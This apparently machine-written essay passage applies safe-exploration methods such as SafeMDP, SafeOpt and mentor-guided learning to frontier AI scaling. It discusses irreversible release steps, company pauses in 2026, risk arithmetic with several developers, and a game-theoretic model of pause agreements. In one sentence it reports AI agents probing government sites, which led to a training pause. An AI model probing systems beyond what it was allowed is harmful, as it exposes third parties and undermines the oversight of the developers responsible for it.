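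Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent must either keep asking its mentor for help at a constant rate or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one. But suppose the mentor's behaviour follows patterns simple enough that an ordinary algorithm could learn them if mistakes were harmless. Then both the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of rounds in which it asks for help can shrink towards zero.

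A follow-up by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extends this to earning high rewards in an environment with permanent traps and infinitely many states. The agent starts without prior knowledge and nobody ever resets it. The regret bound grows with the number of rounds *T* as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants, the average loss per round falls to 0.1 after 10,000 rounds if *n* is 1, but only after 10²² rounds if *n* is 10. The result shows that safe learning with help is possible in principle. It doesn't show that an agent in a complicated world could learn quickly enough to be useful.

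More practical systems do without a proof of safety. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) trains neural networks to imitate a person who blocks dangerous actions. Before each move, the agent simulates several steps ahead, because a fast-moving agent may already be unable to stop by the time a person would object. If the networks predict a catastrophe, a separate planner takes over. In simulated tasks, this method caused fewer catastrophes than the alternatives.

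Cohen and colleagues see a weakness in relying on vetoes. A mentor might fail to recognise a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions when an agent proposes it, even if the mentor would never happen to take those actions. Letting the mentor act instead avoids this problem, but makes it harder for the agent to do anything the mentor wouldn't think of.

A human mentor makes sense for an AI surgeon or a self-driving car, because people know how to perform surgery and drive. Nobody has experience of running a model more capable than any yet built, so a developer has no such mentor for its next scale-up. The developer can ask people to supervise the new model, but this works less well as the model's work becomes harder for them to judge.

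### Which AI steps allow a return

In AI development, what a company can undo often depends on who else has the model or knows about it.

| Step | What the developer can still do | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Training a stronger model in isolation | Stop the run or delete the model | What its staff have learned, and any harm done if the isolation failed |
| Using the model inside the company | Withdraw it | Research and code that other systems already depend on |
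| Selling access to it | Withdraw access | What customers have done with it, including training other models on its answers |
| Publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model | Stop publishing updates | Every copy already downloaded |
| Losing its weights to thieves | Improve security | The stolen copies, which the company may not know about |
| Publishing a method or a striking result | Keep later work secret | Rivals' knowledge of the method, or that the result is possible |

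Withholding a model isn't fully reversible if the company announces what the model can do, because a rival that was unsure whether those capabilities were achievable now has a reason to spend money on reaching them.

SafeMDP's rule that every step must have a safe way back would permit an isolated training run, provided that the isolation held, but would forbid publishing the weights. A developer could instead require that a step stay safe for ever, but this needs a much larger margin. Suppose new tools reduce safety by 0.5 a month. A developer that controls access can withdraw a model with a lower bound of 1.5 before the margin runs out, but if it has published the weights, the losses will eventually exceed any finite margin. If the monthly loss halved each time, the losses would total 1, so a margin of 1.5 would always be enough. To rely on such a limit, the developer would need to know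 how much more people could ever get out of the model, which is harder to estimate than what they can do with it today.

### Pausing and promising to pause

SafeMDP stops when no certified place could extend its safe region, or when it has measured the remaining candidates accurately enough. SafeOpt also stops when no certified step remains. Stopping does little harm in either case.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 resembled this to some extent. According to its *Path to Astra*, the company paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned frontier run on hold until 28 August. The 11-day halt followed in September. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. SafeOpt also resumes expansion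 only after gaining evidence, but it uses a numerical threshold chosen in advance, whereas OpenAI had to judge when it was confident enough.

These pauses were also short. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's illustrative baseline, 11 days is about a tenth of the time it takes to double. Anthropic postponed its next training run by at least six weeks, which is a little over a third of the doubling time. A pause this short matters mostly for what the developer does during it, such as fixing security flaws.

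OpenAI measured GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour and withheld the model while it still could, then released GPT-6.2 Astra. This was closer to rejecting one setting than to stopping altogether. SafeOpt can also pass over one setting and choose another, but only if the other has its own safety certificate. Whether GPT-6.2 Astra had an equivalent depends on how far OpenAI had corrected the behaviour that led it to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra.

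A promise to pause is the closest equivalent in a company's policy to SafeOpt's stopping rule, because the company decides when it will stop before it has a reason to want the next step. Anthropic's earlier policy included such a promise. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported in February that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors.

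On the dial, a developer at *x* = 10 has a lower bound of 0.5 and can't certify a fourfold step. Under the old promise, it would wait until it had better safeguards. Under the new one, whether it waits depends partly on how far along its rivals are, which doesn't make the step any safer. Anthropic's later postponement shows that a company can still pause without having promised to, but outsiders have less reason to count on a pause.

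### Several explorers at once

SafeOpt has only one explorer, but in frontier scaling several companies share the consequences of a disaster. Suppose three developers are at 7, 9 and 13 on the dial, with safety margins of 2.5, 1.5 and −0.5. The third developer endangers everyone, however careful the other two are. If the first two each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and the third has a 20 percent chance, and these risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 21.6 percent. Stopping the two careful developers would lower it only to 20 percent.

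Competition also makes errors in judgement more dangerous. Suppose five companies independently consider the same unsafe step, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 41 percent, so the outcome tends to depend on the most optimistic company. These calculations apply to disasters that spread beyond one company's customers. If a company's model harms only its own customers, a careful rival still protects its customers just as well.

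The argument for continuing is that a rival may advance anyway. If so, a careful developer that stopped would lose its influence over standards, its knowledge of the newest dangers and its ability to build defences with the strongest models, and the world would still face the dangerous step. This is a serious argument, but the presence of a determined rival is not enough to justify continuing.

Suppose a careful company's next step has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If it stops, there is an 80 percent chance that a rival will take a step with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, so the total risk is 8 percent. If the company continues and the rival's behaviour does not change, the total risk is 12.6 percent. Continuing reduces the total only if it cuts the risk from the rival from 8 percent to about 3 percent. Better defences might achieve that, but the company would have to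 explain how, and its rival could use the same argument to justify its own step.

The company's progress may also help the rival. Gan models a follower that advances through its own research and by absorbing the leader's methods. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ

months, where *δ* is here the share of the gap that borrowed knowledge closes each month, and *u* is the ratio of borrowed to independent progress when the leader halts. With *u* = 3.9 and *δ* = 0.132, a follower that was six months behind needs 12 months to catch up, because there is less left to borrow as it gets closer. A leader that fears losing its position may therefore have more time than its lead suggests. The 12 months come from a scenario, though, and Gan chose the other numbers to fit them.

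In the same scenario, a leading country that pauses alone for 12 months lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent. If both countries pause, it falls to 27 percent. The leader cannot pause for longer without its rival's cooperation, because the rival would overtake it after 12 months. If both pause for 24 months, the risk is 7 percent, but only if the first country to finish developing the most advanced AI also ends the danger from the other. If both run their programmes to completion after the 24-month pause, the risk is 79 percent, almost the same as with no pause.

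Gan also shows why rivals might fail to pause even when both want to. The table gives each country's payoff in an illustrative example.

| Choice | If the other pauses | If the other advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Each country gains by advancing whatever the other does, so both advance and get 1.0 each instead of the 2.5 they would get by keeping an agreement to hold back. A promise alone doesn't change this, but monitoring can. Suppose a country that secretly advances has a 32 percent chance of being caught in time, and the other restarts its own programme if it catches the cheating. Cheating then yields 2.5 on average, the same as keeping the agreement. Rival companies that accept shared limits, such as the limits OpenAI backed in November, face a similar problem if they can't check on each other.

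In this model, a pause between rivals gets harder to maintain the longer it lasts. Both sides keep adding computing power, so a follower that cheats would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. Detecting cheating in time therefore takes more and more monitoring, and with Gan's invented costs the agreement can hold only until month 18.9. Verified safety research by both countries would extend this to month 25.5, and halving monitoring costs would extend it to month 31.8.
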